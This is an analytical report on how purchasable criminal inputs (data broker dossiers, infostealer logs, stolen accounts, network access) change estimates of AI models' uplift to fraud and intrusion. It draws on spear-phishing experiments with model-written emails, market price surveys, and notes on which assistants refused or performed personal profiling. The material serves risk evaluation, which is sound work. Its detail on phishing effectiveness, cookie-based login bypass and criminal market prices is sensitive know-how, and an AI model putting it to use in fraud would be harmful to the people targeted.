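A model can lower an attacker's success rate and still raise their profit, so it helps to look at success rates and costs together. In case A, suppose each success brings in $100 and a password costs $5. Without the model, the password adds 7 percentage points to the success rate, worth $7 per attempt, so the attacker buys it. With the model, it adds only 4.5 points, worth $4.50, so the attacker stops buying it. Their success rate falls from 8% to 7.5%, and someone who measured only success would conclude that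 the model had made them slightly worse at fraud. But if the model costs $0.50 per attempt, their profit before other costs rises from $3 to $7 per attempt, which gives them a good reason to make many more attempts.

### Attackers who cannot buy, and mixed populations

The usual uplift estimate still holds when the attacker can't afford an input or nobody sells it, because P01 then equals P00 and P11 equals P10. Many amateurs are in this position. For example, someone with only $1,000 can't buy access to a company's network for $5,000.

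But a model can sometimes make a purchase affordable by lowering the cost of the rest of the attack. Suppose an amateur has $1,000, the access they want costs $700, and the rest of the attack costs $500. They can't afford both unless a model reduces the other costs, say to $200. With the success rates from case B, their chance of success rises from 1% with neither the access nor the model to 24% with both. That uplift of 23 points is larger than either estimate in the table, and all of it depends on the model. For someone on a tight budget, the fairest comparison is between the best attack they could afford without the model and the best they could afford with it.

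Most real populations of attackers include both buyers and non-buyers. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, stresses that an average effect has no meaning without a population to average over. If 60% of attackers in case A buy passwords, the average uplift is:

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 5 points

In case B, the same mix gives 10.4 points. A trial that assigned half its participants to each group would give an average of 9 points, but no individual attacker would have an uplift close to that. Walter and Belo warn of the same problem in medicine, where averaging one treatment's effect over patients with and without a second treatment can mislead if the two interact.

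Ratios need more care, because averaging them across groups can overstate the uplift. In case A, the model raises the whole population's success rate from 5.2% to 10.2%, a ratio of about 2. Averaging the ratios of 1.5 for buyers and 7.5 for everyone else across the population gives 3.9, which is too high because it gives a lot of weight to large ratios among people who seldom succeed.

Weighting by the share of attackers who buy may also be wrong, because buyers are probably more active. A person who commits fraud for a living has more reason to pay for passwords. If each buyer makes five times as many attempts as each non-buyer, buyers account for 88% of attempts, and the average uplift per attempt in case A falls to about 4.3 points. An estimate of total harm would also need to account for buyers choosing richer victims.

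### When the assumptions fail

The worked examples assume that changing one step doesn't affect the others, and that the number of attackers and prices stay fixed. Each assumption is doubtful, and some of the resulting errors raise the uplift estimate while others lower it.

The steps may not be independent, because a purchase can let people reach a step they aren't equipped for. The 20% chance of altering an invoice convincingly in the examples might come from attackers who were skilled enough to get into the mailbox unaided. People who could only get in with a bought password may be worse at altering the invoice too. If their chance is 10%, buyers succeed 4% of the time instead of 8%. If the model in case B still brings everyone up to 60%, it raises buyers from 4% to 24%, an uplift of 20 percentage points or a factor of 6, so the relative uplift is no longer the same with and without the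 purchase.

The model may also need the purchased input to work well. Without facts about the company, it might produce a generic invoice that raises the second step's success rate only to 30%. If the bought password opens a mailbox full of real invoices to copy, the model might raise that rate to 60%. The uplift would then rise from 0.5 to 16 percentage points, or from 1.5 times to 3 times as a ratio. A researcher who tested the model without those invoices and assumed that the ratio carried over would expect a buyer to succeed 12% of the time, half the true rate of 24%.

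Limited time also links the steps. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with limited time whose output is the product of how well each task is done, much as an attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest, which changes the return to automating them. Buying an input also frees time. If buyers in case B use that time to raise their chance of success at the last step from 50% to 60%, the AI model's uplift for them grows from 16 points to about 19.

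Attackers may buy less than the cost formula predicts, because using a purchased input can interrupt automated work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study companies that can assign each step of a job to a person or to AI. When AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the final result, so a company may give AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid an interruption. Similarly, an attacker whose AI agent researches a target and writes the message in one run might not buy a seller's file, even one better than the agent's own research, if using it means stopping to check it and feed it in. Demirer and colleagues find evidence of this pattern in ordinary occupations and business processes, where a step is more likely to go to AI if the steps next to it do. That criminals organise their work in the same way is a guess.

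Assuming a fixed number of attackers can understate the increase in successful attacks. Suppose that 100 attackers each make 100 attempts and all of them buy passwords. In case A, the model raises their successes from 800 to 1,200. If the better odds also attract 50 more attackers like them, the total rises to 1,800, an increase of 1,000 rather than 400. The uplift per attempt is 4 percentage points either way. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for better odds attracting more attackers, though one would expect this to happen.

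When a model and a purchased input are complements, together they can attract people whom neither would attract alone. In case B, suppose each success is again worth $100, an attempt takes $5 of effort, a password costs $10, and the model costs $5, mostly in time spent learning to use it. The attacker expects to lose $4 per attempt with neither and $7 with only one, but to make $4 with both. Milgrom and Roberts describe the same effect in companies, where several changes can lose money separately but make money together. A researcher who tested the model on its own would find that it increased the attacker's expected loss, and wouldn't predict any new attackers.

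Van Wegberg and colleagues provide some evidence about how much purchases alone attract newcomers. They start from the common view that buying makes it easier to get started in cybercrime because criminals can replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy". They examined sales on eight online markets between 2011 and 2017 and found most components of cybercrime on offer, but often in limited forms and with modest sales. The lack of strong growth suggested to them that important parts of the work remained hard to outsource. If so, there may be many would-be attackers whom the market has not equipped but a model could. However, their data predate modern AI models and cover only one kind of market.

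If models are good substitutes for an input, demand for it should fall and sellers may have to cut their prices. Suppose a model can produce a substitute for a $5 file for $0.50, and the file's price drops to $3 once models become common. A researcher who surveys prices today would calculate that the model saves an attacker $2.50. Compared with a world without such models, the saving is $4.50, and even criminals who never use a model save $2 on every file. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists spillovers between participants among the threats to a trial's validity, and a shared market creates a spillover that researchers can't prevent by keeping the groups with and without model access apart. The $2.50 figure is right for a developer who wants to know what one more model adds today, but too low for a government that wants to know how AI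 has affected fraud overall.

If the model and the input are complements, demand for the input rises instead. Its price might go up, and some poorer attackers could then no longer afford it, so the usual uplift estimate would apply to them again. Or sellers might use models themselves to supply more at the same price.

In price theory, two inputs are complements if raising the price of one reduces the use of the other, a definition Milgrom and Roberts mention before adopting a broader one. This suggests a rough test with market data. If sales of stolen passwords rise as capable models get cheaper, the two are probably complements, and if sales fall, they are probably substitutes. Police raids and better login security also affect sales, so it would be hard to draw a firm conclusion.

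## Dossiers: bought personal data against profiles built by a model

A bought dossier can replace much of a model's research, but a fraudster must still turn the facts into a message that the target will believe. A model can also write that message, which a seller of personal data does not do. Buying a dossier should therefore reduce the uplift from a model's research but not the uplift from its writing. It may even increase the latter, because a model that writes well can produce a more convincing message when it has good facts.

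Phishing studies often send emails that a model has both researched and written, so they measure the two jobs together. Some report enough detail to separate them.

### What personal data costs

Bought dossiers come from several kinds of seller. Data brokers gather personal data from public records, apps and other businesses and sell it, mostly legally. People-search sites are brokers that let customers look up a person in public records. Other sellers deal in records stolen from a company or government, or copied in bulk from websites. *When LLMs Go Online*, by Kim, Song and colleagues, describes attackers who scrape social networks for personal data and sell it on hacker forums.

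The legal trade is easier to study because researchers can place orders. Sherman, Barton and colleagues at Duke University bought eight files from three brokers for *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), during a year-long project that ended in November 2023. The last column shows the price per person multiplied by the number of people.

| What the file held | People | Price per person | Whole order |
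|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details, age, marital status, home value, interests such as gambling | 5,000 | $0.12 | $600 |
| Contact details with mobile number | 5,000 | $0.125 | $625 |
| Contact details (two files, one of them on friends and family) | 5,000 each | $0.20 | $1,000 each |
| Contact details, income, net worth, credit rating, religion | 4,951 | $0.213 | about $1,050 |
| Contact details, 15 health conditions | 15,000 | about $0.22 | about $3,300 |
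| Contact details, net worth, credit rating, children's ages, ethnicity | 5,048 | $0.25 | about $1,260 |
| Contact details with mobile number, ordered from an Asian web domain | 5,000 | $0.32 | $1,600 |

A file's price had little to do with how much it contained. The file with the highest price per person held only contact details, while the cheapest added several facts about each person's household and habits. Other brokers advertised much larger orders of data on military personnel for as little as one cent per person.

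These low prices are per record, but the researchers bought records only in bulk. Their cheapest order cost $600, more than half of what an amateur at the bottom of RAND's scale can spend on a whole operation. A bulk order is good value for a criminal who wants to write to thousands of people. A criminal targeting one particular finance clerk would have to pay for thousands of strangers' records as well, or find a seller who offers single records.

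The brokers' checks on buyers were inconsistent. Of the 12 brokers the team contacted, five, including the three that sold the files, asked only for payment details. Others wanted a phone call or evidence that the buyer was a real company, and two refused to sell because the team had no website and wasn't a "verified" company. The researchers had decided not to lie about who they were, so a practised fraudster might have got past more of these checks.

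These files also lack some of the information that invoice fraud requires. A fraudster could learn from them where someone lives and roughly how much money they have, but the fields that Sherman et al. list don't include coworkers, current projects or suppliers. A web search can often find a person's coworkers but would seldom find their credit rating. A broker's file and a model's research therefore overlap mainly in contact details, and an attacker might well want both.

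Stolen company records could fill more of the gap, because a leaked email archive may contain the actual messages between a customer and a supplier. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) remarks in passing that breached datasets are costly and difficult to access, which makes public social media more attractive. But a fraud gang may easily afford data that is too expensive for an amateur.

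### Collecting facts with a model

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested how well models could collect personal data. They gave an AI agent the names of ten leading universities and had it list the computer science professors at each one, then find their contact details. Using GPT-4o with web search and browsing, the agent found 570 professors. It got the email address right for 95.9% of them, the office address for 91.2% and the phone number for 71.4%.

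The 95.9% is the share of the listed professors whose email address the agent found, though Kim and colleagues call it precision. They asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any of the five answers matched what was online. An attacker who got five different answers wouldn't know which to trust. Still, the models are now more than two years old, and current ones would probably do better.

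With a simpler agent that could search but not open web pages, collecting one person's details took 9.1 seconds and cost 2.2 cents on average, at 2024 prices. That agent was worse at finding phone numbers and offices, so the 95.9% result may have cost more.

Even so, the model was about 10 cents per person cheaper than the cheapest Duke file. By the make-or-buy reasoning in the previous section, it saves an attacker who would otherwise have bought the data only those 10 cents, and it saves nothing against the advertised bulk price of one cent. The comparison is rough, because a professor's office number and a soldier's home address are different goods, but the amounts are tiny either way. For contact details, an attacker with some money gains little from a model's research except not having to deal with a seller or pay for a large order.

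The collecting was also easy because universities publish so much about their staff. In a separate part of the study, Kim and colleagues gave models the email addresses of 60 volunteers, had the models write phishing emails to them, and asked the volunteers to check the facts. At most 12% of the academics said none of the information in an email was accurate. Among people in other jobs, the figure reached 41%, even when the model could search the web. A bought file could add the most for people outside academia, who have less about them online.

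A fuller profile takes more work. Lin, Pi and colleagues, in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, built a system that starts with only a name and compiles a person's jobs, education, publications and associations, with a source for each claim. They tested it on members of their own team and reported no error rate, so we can't compare its accuracy with a seller's. They found that much of its value came from cleaning up the results, which meant recognising different versions of the same name, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts over details such as a person's current employer. A bought file may have the same faults. Brokers told customers that their records were verified, but Sherman and colleagues couldn't establish how.

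Lin and colleagues also found that consumer assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research often refused to profile a person. In Kim and colleagues' study, Gemini refused to collect the professors' details, but GPT-4o and Claude collected them. These refusals hinder an amateur with no money, but an attacker who can buy the same facts doesn't need the model to collect them. A developer who measured the benefit of refusals against a web-search baseline would therefore probably overestimate it.

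### The TU Berlin field experiment

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested both jobs in real inboxes. The team, led from TU Berlin, sent phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of another German university as part of its security training. They measured how many people clicked the link, though a click is only the first step towards stealing a password or money.

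For each email address, a program searched the web and downloaded the first five results. One model extracted facts about the person, and another condensed them into a profile. A third chose a plausible sender, and a fine-tuned version of that third model wrote the email. All were fairly small open models from 2024 and early 2025 that the team could run on its own hardware.

The searches found public information about 4,010 employees. Of these, 3,310 were assigned emails that the models had personalised, 100 were assigned emails that a researcher had personalised by hand, and 600 were assigned generic emails. The other 3,731 employees had no public information to use, so they got generic emails too.

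About 4% of people clicked on the generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them. The rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by the models and 24.2% for those personalised by hand. The university had warned its staff about the exercise, which probably lowered all the rates. It also let the emails past its spam filter, but this may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the team exposed it to the attacks.

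Czybik and colleagues overstate the effect of personalisation by a model when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. Most of the people who got generic emails had no public information about them, and those people clicked less. Among employees who did have public information, 32 of 547 (5.9%) clicked on a generic email. The 10.0% click rate for personalised emails also needs correcting, because it counts all emails sent, while the other rates count only those delivered. Counting only delivered emails raises it to 10.4%. Personalisation by the models therefore raised the rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, which is slightly less than double but still far more than chance would explain.

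Only 99 people in the hand-personalised group received their emails, and 24 of them clicked, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 34%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the models' rate. However, a single senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote all of these emails, so a typical criminal might do much worse.

This researcher had five minutes to study five web pages about each person and two minutes to write the email. Czybik and colleagues gave the researcher the same information as the models, so the experiment comes close to comparing human and model emails written from the same dossier. The table shows click rates on delivered emails and includes only employees who had public information available about them.

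| Writer | Generic email | Email using public facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) |
| Person | 4.9% (14 of 283) | 24.2% (24 of 99) |

Facts added 19 percentage points for the human writer and less than 4 for the models. The two generic emails were about different subjects, so the middle column isn't a clean comparison of writers. But the right-hand column suggests that these models fell short mainly because they lacked the skill to use facts, which no seller of personal data could have supplied.

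Some of the gap may still come from how the data was collected. The researcher read the web pages directly, while the model that wrote the emails was given only a profile built by other small models. Czybik and colleagues think poor profiles were their system's main limitation, and in a small trial ChatGPT produced better ones. If they are right, an attacker with a system like theirs might benefit from a clean, bought dossier, but an attacker with a better model would need it less. They also treat the researcher's 24.2% as an upper limit on what better models could achieve, though there is no obvious reason why a model couldn't beat one person who had two minutes per email.

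The models' clearest advantage was cost. Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on searches and estimate that 50 hours on a rented processor would cost about $100. That makes about $120 for 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each. Their introduction gives $150 for the 3,310 people assigned to these emails, or 4.5 cents each, without explaining the difference. The itemised figure is easier to trust, but both are so low that the difference hardly matters.

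Split by running time, this cost is about 2 cents per person for searching, extracting facts and writing profiles, and about 1 cent for choosing a sender and writing the email. An attacker with a bought file could skip the first part, but even the cheapest Duke file cost 12 cents per person. Someone who can set up such a system would have little reason to buy facts that are already public.

The human researcher needed seven minutes per email. At $10 an hour, that comes to about $1.17 per email and $4.80 per click, compared with about 30 cents per click for the models. An attacker would do better to hire the expert for one valuable target and use the models for thousands of ordinary ones.

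### Models against experts in a smaller trial

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found that fully automated emails got the same click rate as emails by human experts. They published the study in 2026 but used models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o for research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing. They randomly divided 101 people, recruited mostly through universities, into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails, the control, 54% for both expert and fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited.

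The experts and the models worked from different facts. The automated tool compiled a detailed profile of each person, including their recent projects and collaborators, while the experts used only a general idea of what people studied or worked on. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the experts wrote one email about a research project that would suit everyone in the group. This email did as well as the individually tailored ones. Perhaps detailed profiles add little once a message suits its audience, or perhaps the experts wrote better and the models made up for it with better facts. The trial's results are consistent with either explanation.

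A technical error further weakens the comparison. It changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got those emails clicked. That leaves 5 clicks from the other 13 people, or 38%. These groups are too small to show whether the experts did better or worse than the models.

The study is more useful for showing how long the research and writing each take. When the researchers did the work by hand for four targets, they needed about 23 minutes to research each person and 10 minutes to write the email. Buying a suitable dossier would therefore save a fraudster without a model about 70% of the time, leaving only the email to write. The automated tool did both tasks for about 4 cents at 2024 prices. Its profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

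Including purchases would considerably change the study's profit estimates. In one scenario, Heiding and colleagues consider a phisher who could otherwise earn the 2024 global average wage of $2.25 an hour. They assume that 2.35% of clicks, a rate taken from ordinary online marketing, lead to a payoff of $136. After subtracting the wage, they estimate a profit of $1.20 an hour for expert emails and $98 for automated ones, about 80 times as much.

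The estimate for experts assumes 30 minutes per email, most of which would be research. Suppose the phisher instead pays 25 cents for a person's details, as in one of the Duke orders, spends ten minutes writing and gets the same click rate. The profit would be about $6.60 an hour by the same formula. The automated tool would be about 15 times as profitable as this market baseline, rather than 80 times. A 25-cent record probably wouldn't contain everything the phisher wanted, so the true figure may be somewhere in between. But the original comparison also exaggerates the models' advantage by counting 30 minutes for every expert email, when the experts wrote one and reused it.

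### Whether a richer dossier would help

Czybik and colleagues found that employees with long model-written profiles were the least likely to click on phishing messages, although one would expect phishing to work best on people whose lives are most visible online. The click rate was 6.3% for employees with long profiles, 12.1% for those with medium ones and 12.7% for those with short ones.

Compared with generic emails, personalised emails raised the click rate from 5.5% to 12.7% among people with short profiles, but only from 5.5% to 6.3% among people with long profiles. The generic rates are imprecise because they come from about 180 people in each group, but they give no sign that people with long profiles were harder to fool in general.

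Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models used long profiles badly, by paraphrasing the facts and drifting away from the person's actual interests. Their measurements only partly support this. The median email reused 17% of the profile's words when the profile was long and 18% otherwise, which seems too small a difference to halve the click rate. The people with long profiles may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't see. For example, a well-known professor may get more unsolicited conference invitations and be more suspicious of them, without being any better at spotting a fake password reset. Profile lengths weren't randomly assigned, so the lower click rate is weak evidence that extra facts do harm.

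Other studies give clearer evidence that extra facts soon stop helping. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had models write emails based on public posts from 200 Instagram accounts. Most of the usable information came from the first few posts, and there was little to gain after about ten. A typical profile mentioned eight or nine distinct people, places, organisations and similar details, but a finished email used only one or two facts about the target. The model made up most of the rest. The low number of facts used partly reflects the study's design, which built each email around a single theme.

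If an email has room for only one or two facts, most of a long dossier will go unused, but the dossier could still be valuable if it gave the attacker a better fact to use. In an older experiment that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite, using information from a target's social network raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. That effect is much larger than the one the models achieved with public facts in the TU Berlin experiment, though the settings were very different.

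Kim and colleagues' survey of 60 volunteers allows a direct test of what facts add when the same model writes the email. With web search, the share who said they would click rose from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o and from 22% to 27% for Claude. Claude's whole increase came from academics, with no change among people in other jobs. These increases amount to only six people for GPT-4o and three for Claude, and the volunteers were only reporting what they would do.

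*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of how richer facts affect phishing emails. It collected job details from 180 American workers and had GPT-4o use them to write phishing emails at four levels of detail. The first level used only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker and a shared project. Each person rated emails from all four levels, which avoids the main weakness of the TU Berlin comparison, where the people with more information were not the same people as those with less. The workers knew that the emails were simulated phishing.

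Each additional level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds that a participant said they would click by 28%. From the first level to the fourth, the odds roughly doubled. These gains are modest, given that the facts came from the targets themselves and few attackers could expect such a reliable dossier. Extra detail could also backfire. Participants became suspicious when an email was vague, contained a mistake or came through a channel their workplace wouldn't use for such a request.

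Francia and colleagues conclude that details have to fit the target's work, and that adding more of them isn't enough. In an exploratory analysis, emails from a named person who mentioned the target's coworker did better than emails from a department. The Duke files would help little here because they describe a person's household and finances rather than their working relationships. A model could find a coworker's name on a company website for a few cents. The length or price of a bought dossier is therefore a poor guide to how much it reduces a model's uplift. The reduction depends on whether the dossier contains useful facts that the model couldn't have found.

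None of these trials tested that, because none gave a person and a model the same bought dossier. The TU Berlin experiment came closest, but all its facts came from free web searches. A bought file might include private details, such as the amount of an unpaid invoice, which the target would expect only the real supplier to know. A fact like that could make even a mediocre email much more persuasive. It might then help a weak writer more than an expert, in which case models like those in the TU Berlin experiment would gain more from bought data than their results with public facts suggest.

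## Stolen credentials, network access and exploits: prices and supply

An attacker who buys a stolen login may not need to deceive anyone, which is what a dossier helps with. The effect of such purchases on a model's uplift depends on what stolen logins, network access and exploits cost, and on how easily attackers can get them.

Researchers know a fair amount about what stolen credentials, network access and exploits cost, but much less about how often an attacker could find any that fit a particular target.

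### From one infected computer to a company network

An employee might download a pirated game containing an infostealer onto a laptop they also use for work. The criminal behind such an infection probably didn't write the malware. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) reports that developers rented out infostealers for $125 to $200 a month in 2022, and that some sold unlimited use for $1,000. A renter gets a working program and a control panel for collecting the stolen data, but still has to get the program onto people's computers.

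Once the infostealer has sent back a log, the criminal can use it or sell it. A buyer gets the logins for dozens of accounts at once without having to deploy malware or phish anyone, but has to find out which logins work and whether any are worth using. Some of the passwords will be wrong from the start, because the malware also saves the victim's typing mistakes.

The cookies in a log can be more useful than the passwords. Many websites ask for extra proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, when someone logs in from an unfamiliar computer. Marjanov and Hutchings explain in *SoK*, a review of research on stolen-data markets, that a log can hold enough detail about the victim's browser for a buyer to imitate it and avoid suspicion. A phished password doesn't come with that detail, so for some accounts a bought log gets the attacker further than a phishing email written by a model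 would.

Some buyers pick out the accounts that work and resell them one at a time. The next buyer only has to use the account, for example by spending its balance or reading its owner's mail.

If the log contains a login for the employer's systems, that login may be sold as initial access. DarkOwl's *Stealer Logs* (2026), an overview from a company that monitors these markets, describes access brokers searching millions of logs for company logins, which they repackage and sell for much more. An extortion gang that buys one starts inside the network but still has to carry out the rest of the attack.

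### What logs and single accounts cost

Nurmi and colleagues collected data at three points in this trade:

- They gathered 245 collections of logs from 2019 and 2020, which criminals had shared through a hacking forum and related chat channels. The collections covered 1.8 million victims of 14 malware networks.
- They recorded listings on Genesis Market, a shop for stolen logins and browser data, from April 2019 to May 2022. These covered about 480,000 victims. The FBI seized the shop's website in April 2023.
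- They copied almost 34,000 pages from a shop for single accounts between November 2021 and June 2022. Sellers there described their goods in any way they liked, so the researchers took prices from a sample of 599 pages that they had checked by hand.

To show that the shared logs and the goods on Genesis came from the same infections, the researchers also looked for victims who used several websites that no one else in the data used. Of 2,116 such victims on Genesis, 106 (5%) also appeared in the shared logs. The true overlap must be larger, because the method can match only people with unusual browsing habits.

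The median asking price on Genesis was $5, and 91% of prices were between $1 and $20. The most expensive listings cost about $350. Each additional website in a log added about 5 cents to the price. In the shop for single accounts, the median was $7, and 91% of prices were between $1 and $30.

One account therefore cost slightly more than all the logins from one computer, even though the average victim on Genesis had logins for 48 services. The higher price makes sense if the seller had checked that the account worked and had something in it, and some sellers advertised the balance. The prices suggest that buyers could get this sorting and checking done for a few dollars per account, so a model that did the same work would save them only that much.

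Lykousas, Koutsokostas and colleagues (2021), in *The Cynicism of Modern Cybercrime*, found similar prices in shops on the open web. In spring 2020 they collected 64,726 listings, most of them labelled as accounts, from 2,906 sellers. The median price was $5, and about 62% of listings cost between $1 and $10. Some of the listings above $500 were sellers' terms of service or contact details, priced absurdly high so that nobody would buy them by accident.

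Listings like these can distort the mean price but hardly affect the median. The curve that Lykousas and colleagues fitted to their prices implies a mean of about $17, more than three times the median. The median is therefore the better estimate of what a typical attacker has to pay.

Some stolen credentials are free. *DarkGram* (2024) examined 690 messaging-service posts that claimed to share stolen logins, often as an attached file. About 88% of the posts shared passwords and the rest shared session cookies. Judging by the file names, nearly a fifth of the files held 10,000 or more credentials. The log collections Nurmi and colleagues found were also free. The researchers suggest that the criminals might have finished with the victims or been giving out samples to advertise their skills.

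An attacker with no budget may therefore still have some stolen passwords, though free ones are probably older than those for sale, and many other people will have tried them. A study that limits its comparison group to ordinary web search excludes free passwords as well as purchased ones, so it may set the baseline slightly too low even for an amateur with no money.

### Which logs buyers choose

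A seller can ask any price, so listings alone don't show what buyers pay. Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, were able to measure sales on an invitation-only Russian market because it removed each item once someone bought it. The market sold "profiles", infostealer logs with the details needed to imitate the victim's browser. From January to June 2021, the researchers' software recorded a random quarter of the new profiles each night, then checked for six days which ones had gone. Buyers could also reserve a profile for half an hour, so the researchers didn't count a profile as sold if it later reappeared.

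Of 11,357 profiles in the final sample, 1,193 (10.5%) sold by the next nightly check. Sales then dropped sharply, and the first day accounted for 58% of all observed sales.

Scaling up to the whole market, Campobasso and Allodi estimate that it sold up to about 700 profiles a day and took in between $540,000 and $715,000 over the 161 days. Their detailed estimates of daily sales average roughly $3,000 to $4,000, with peaks of $7,200 on cautious assumptions and $16,400 on generous ones. The "up to" $4,000 a day in their summary is therefore closer to an average day than to the busiest one.

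The profiles that sold were not typical of those on offer:

| Region | Share of profiles offered | Share of profiles sold | Median price offered | Median price sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 62% | 44% | $15 | $7 |
| North America | 12% | 35% | $18 | $21 |

Buyers would pay more than the usual price for profiles of North American victims, but they mostly bought cheap European ones. A risk model that used the median asking price would overestimate what buyers paid for European logs by about a factor of two and slightly underestimate the price of North American logs.

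The mean asking price across all regions was $21.32, much higher than the mean of about $9 that Nurmi and colleagues' figures imply for Genesis. The two markets seem to have been very similar otherwise. Both provided a browser extension for using the stolen data, and prices on both ran from $1 to $350. One possible reason for the gap is that Campobasso and Allodi recorded only new profiles, while Nurmi and colleagues' data would have included older stock. Nurmi and colleagues also found that the victim's country had no effect on price, whereas Campobasso and Allodi found higher prices for richer countries. That difference may be partly because North American profiles contained more logins.

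Campobasso and Allodi also built a statistical model of what made a profile sell. Buyers preferred victims who lived in wealthy countries and used newer operating systems, and the type of browser mattered a lot. The number and kind of logins had little effect. The model explained only 28% of the variation in sales, so it misses much of what influenced buyers. Buyers may have preferred Chrome because the market's extension was made for it.

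Campobasso and Allodi suggest that most profiles have enough logins to be useful, so buyers look for a victim with money and a profile that will work. Because these buyers don't mind who the victim is, a profile is a close substitute for phishing, and a model that writes phishing emails may add little for them. But a fraudster who needs a particular clerk's mailbox can't pick whichever profile looks best.

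### Supply since the seizure of Genesis

The seizure of Genesis seems to have moved the trade to other markets without reducing it much. DarkOwl cites a 670% increase in activity on a rival market afterwards. The security company Rapid7 found more than 180,000 logs for sale on one leading market in the first half of 2025, or about 30,000 a month. Logs there typically cost around $10, twice the median on Genesis. This is weak evidence that prices have risen, because the markets and methods differ. Almost any attacker could afford either price.

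Three sellers offered about 80% of the logs on that market. Despite this concentration, recent police operations have had only temporary effects on supply. In May 2025, police disrupted the most popular infostealer and seized about 2,300 of its web domains. Rapid7 notes that the infostealer was reportedly returning within two months, while competing programs gained users. *Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of how people get infected, used 53,896 logs that a monitoring company observed between June and August 2025, just after the disruption.

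Individual markets disappear more easily than the goods they sell. Marjanov and Hutchings reviewed 31 studies that named 56 markets, only 14 of which appeared more than once. They also found that markets have been closing sooner over time. A price from any one study may soon be out of date, but a market's closure doesn't mean that attackers can no longer buy what it sold.

A plentiful supply still doesn't guarantee a login for a chosen company. If the 180,000 logs were spread evenly over the 4 billion internet users that Nurmi and colleagues assume, there would be about a 2% chance that they included anyone from a given company of 500 people. That person's log might also contain no work logins, since the most common logins in Nurmi and colleagues' data were for consumer services such as Google, Facebook and the game Roblox.

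The real chance is higher than 2%, because attackers can use other markets and older logs. DarkOwl cites a finding from the telecoms company Verizon that 54% of ransomware victims had company credentials in infostealer logs before the attack. This suggests many companies have some exposure. The finding doesn't show that the attackers used those credentials, and without the same figure for companies that weren't attacked, it is hard to know how much the logs raised the risk.

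Phishing with a model has an advantage over buying logs because the attacker can target any company. In the TU Berlin experiment, model-written emails cost about 30 cents per click. If one click in ten produced a working password, which is only a guess, each password would cost $3. That is cheaper than a typical log in 2025, though a second login check may then stop the attacker, and a stolen cookie would have avoided that check. For targeted attacks, the usual estimate of a model's phishing uplift may therefore be nearly right whenever no suitable log is on sale.

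### Access to company networks

Academic research contains little data on the price of network access. The studies that Marjanov and Hutchings reviewed mostly concern payment cards, account logins and personal data. The available figures on network access come from security companies, which sell protection against these attacks and so have a commercial reason to make the trade look alarming.

Rapid7 examined three forums between July and December 2024 and found a mean asking price of about $2,700 for network access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*, 39% of the offers cost between $500 and $1,000. The technology news site SecurityBrief US reports that most listings were below $1,000, so the median must have been too. The mean was also above the typical price in an earlier year-long survey by the intelligence firm KELA. The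 typical price was $1,000, but expensive offers for large companies raised the mean to $5,400, according to Dark Reading's *Average Cost to Buy Access to a Compromised Company*.

Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports a mean asking price of $113,275 for the second half of 2025, more than 40 times the mean a year earlier. Rapid7 concludes that brokers are finding larger victims and have become greedier.

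Most of this increase probably comes from one forum, which had by far the highest prices and was one of two that Rapid7 added to its survey that year. The other new forum had a mean price of about $6,400. If every listing gave a price and the remaining forums were also near $6,400, the expensive forum's mean would have been about $260,000. Among the three original forums, the average price rose sixfold on one and halved on another, and the third had too few listings to analyse. Rapid7 doesn't give a median for 2025.

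The $1,000 figure is a much better guide than the $113,275 one to what an ordinary attacker would pay for network access, although it is more than a year older. The choice matters a lot for estimates of uplift. At $1,000, a professional with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 could buy access and have most of the money left, while an amateur with $1,000 would have to spend nearly all of it. At $113,275, nobody below the level of a crime syndicate could afford access, so a model that helped smaller groups break in would seem to offer something they couldn't buy.

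These are all asking prices. The surveys don't show how many listings led to a sale or whether buyers bargained. On the market Campobasso and Allodi studied, most profiles went unsold. If overpriced network access also tends not to sell, the mean sale price could be far below the mean asking price.

What a buyer gets for the money also varies. Rapid7 reported that 71.4% of the 2024 offers came with a stated level of privilege, meaning what the stolen login allows its user to do. The most common levels in late 2025 were:

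- Domain user (43% of the offers that gave a level), which is an ordinary employee's account on the company network.
- Domain administrator (32%), which can control most of the computers on the network.
- Local administrator (13%), which has full control of one machine.

Someone who buys an ordinary employee's account still has to gain wider control, which a model might help with, while someone who buys a domain administrator's account can skip much of that work. Two offers at the same price can therefore replace different parts of an attack, so a study that simulated such a purchase would have to specify the privilege level.

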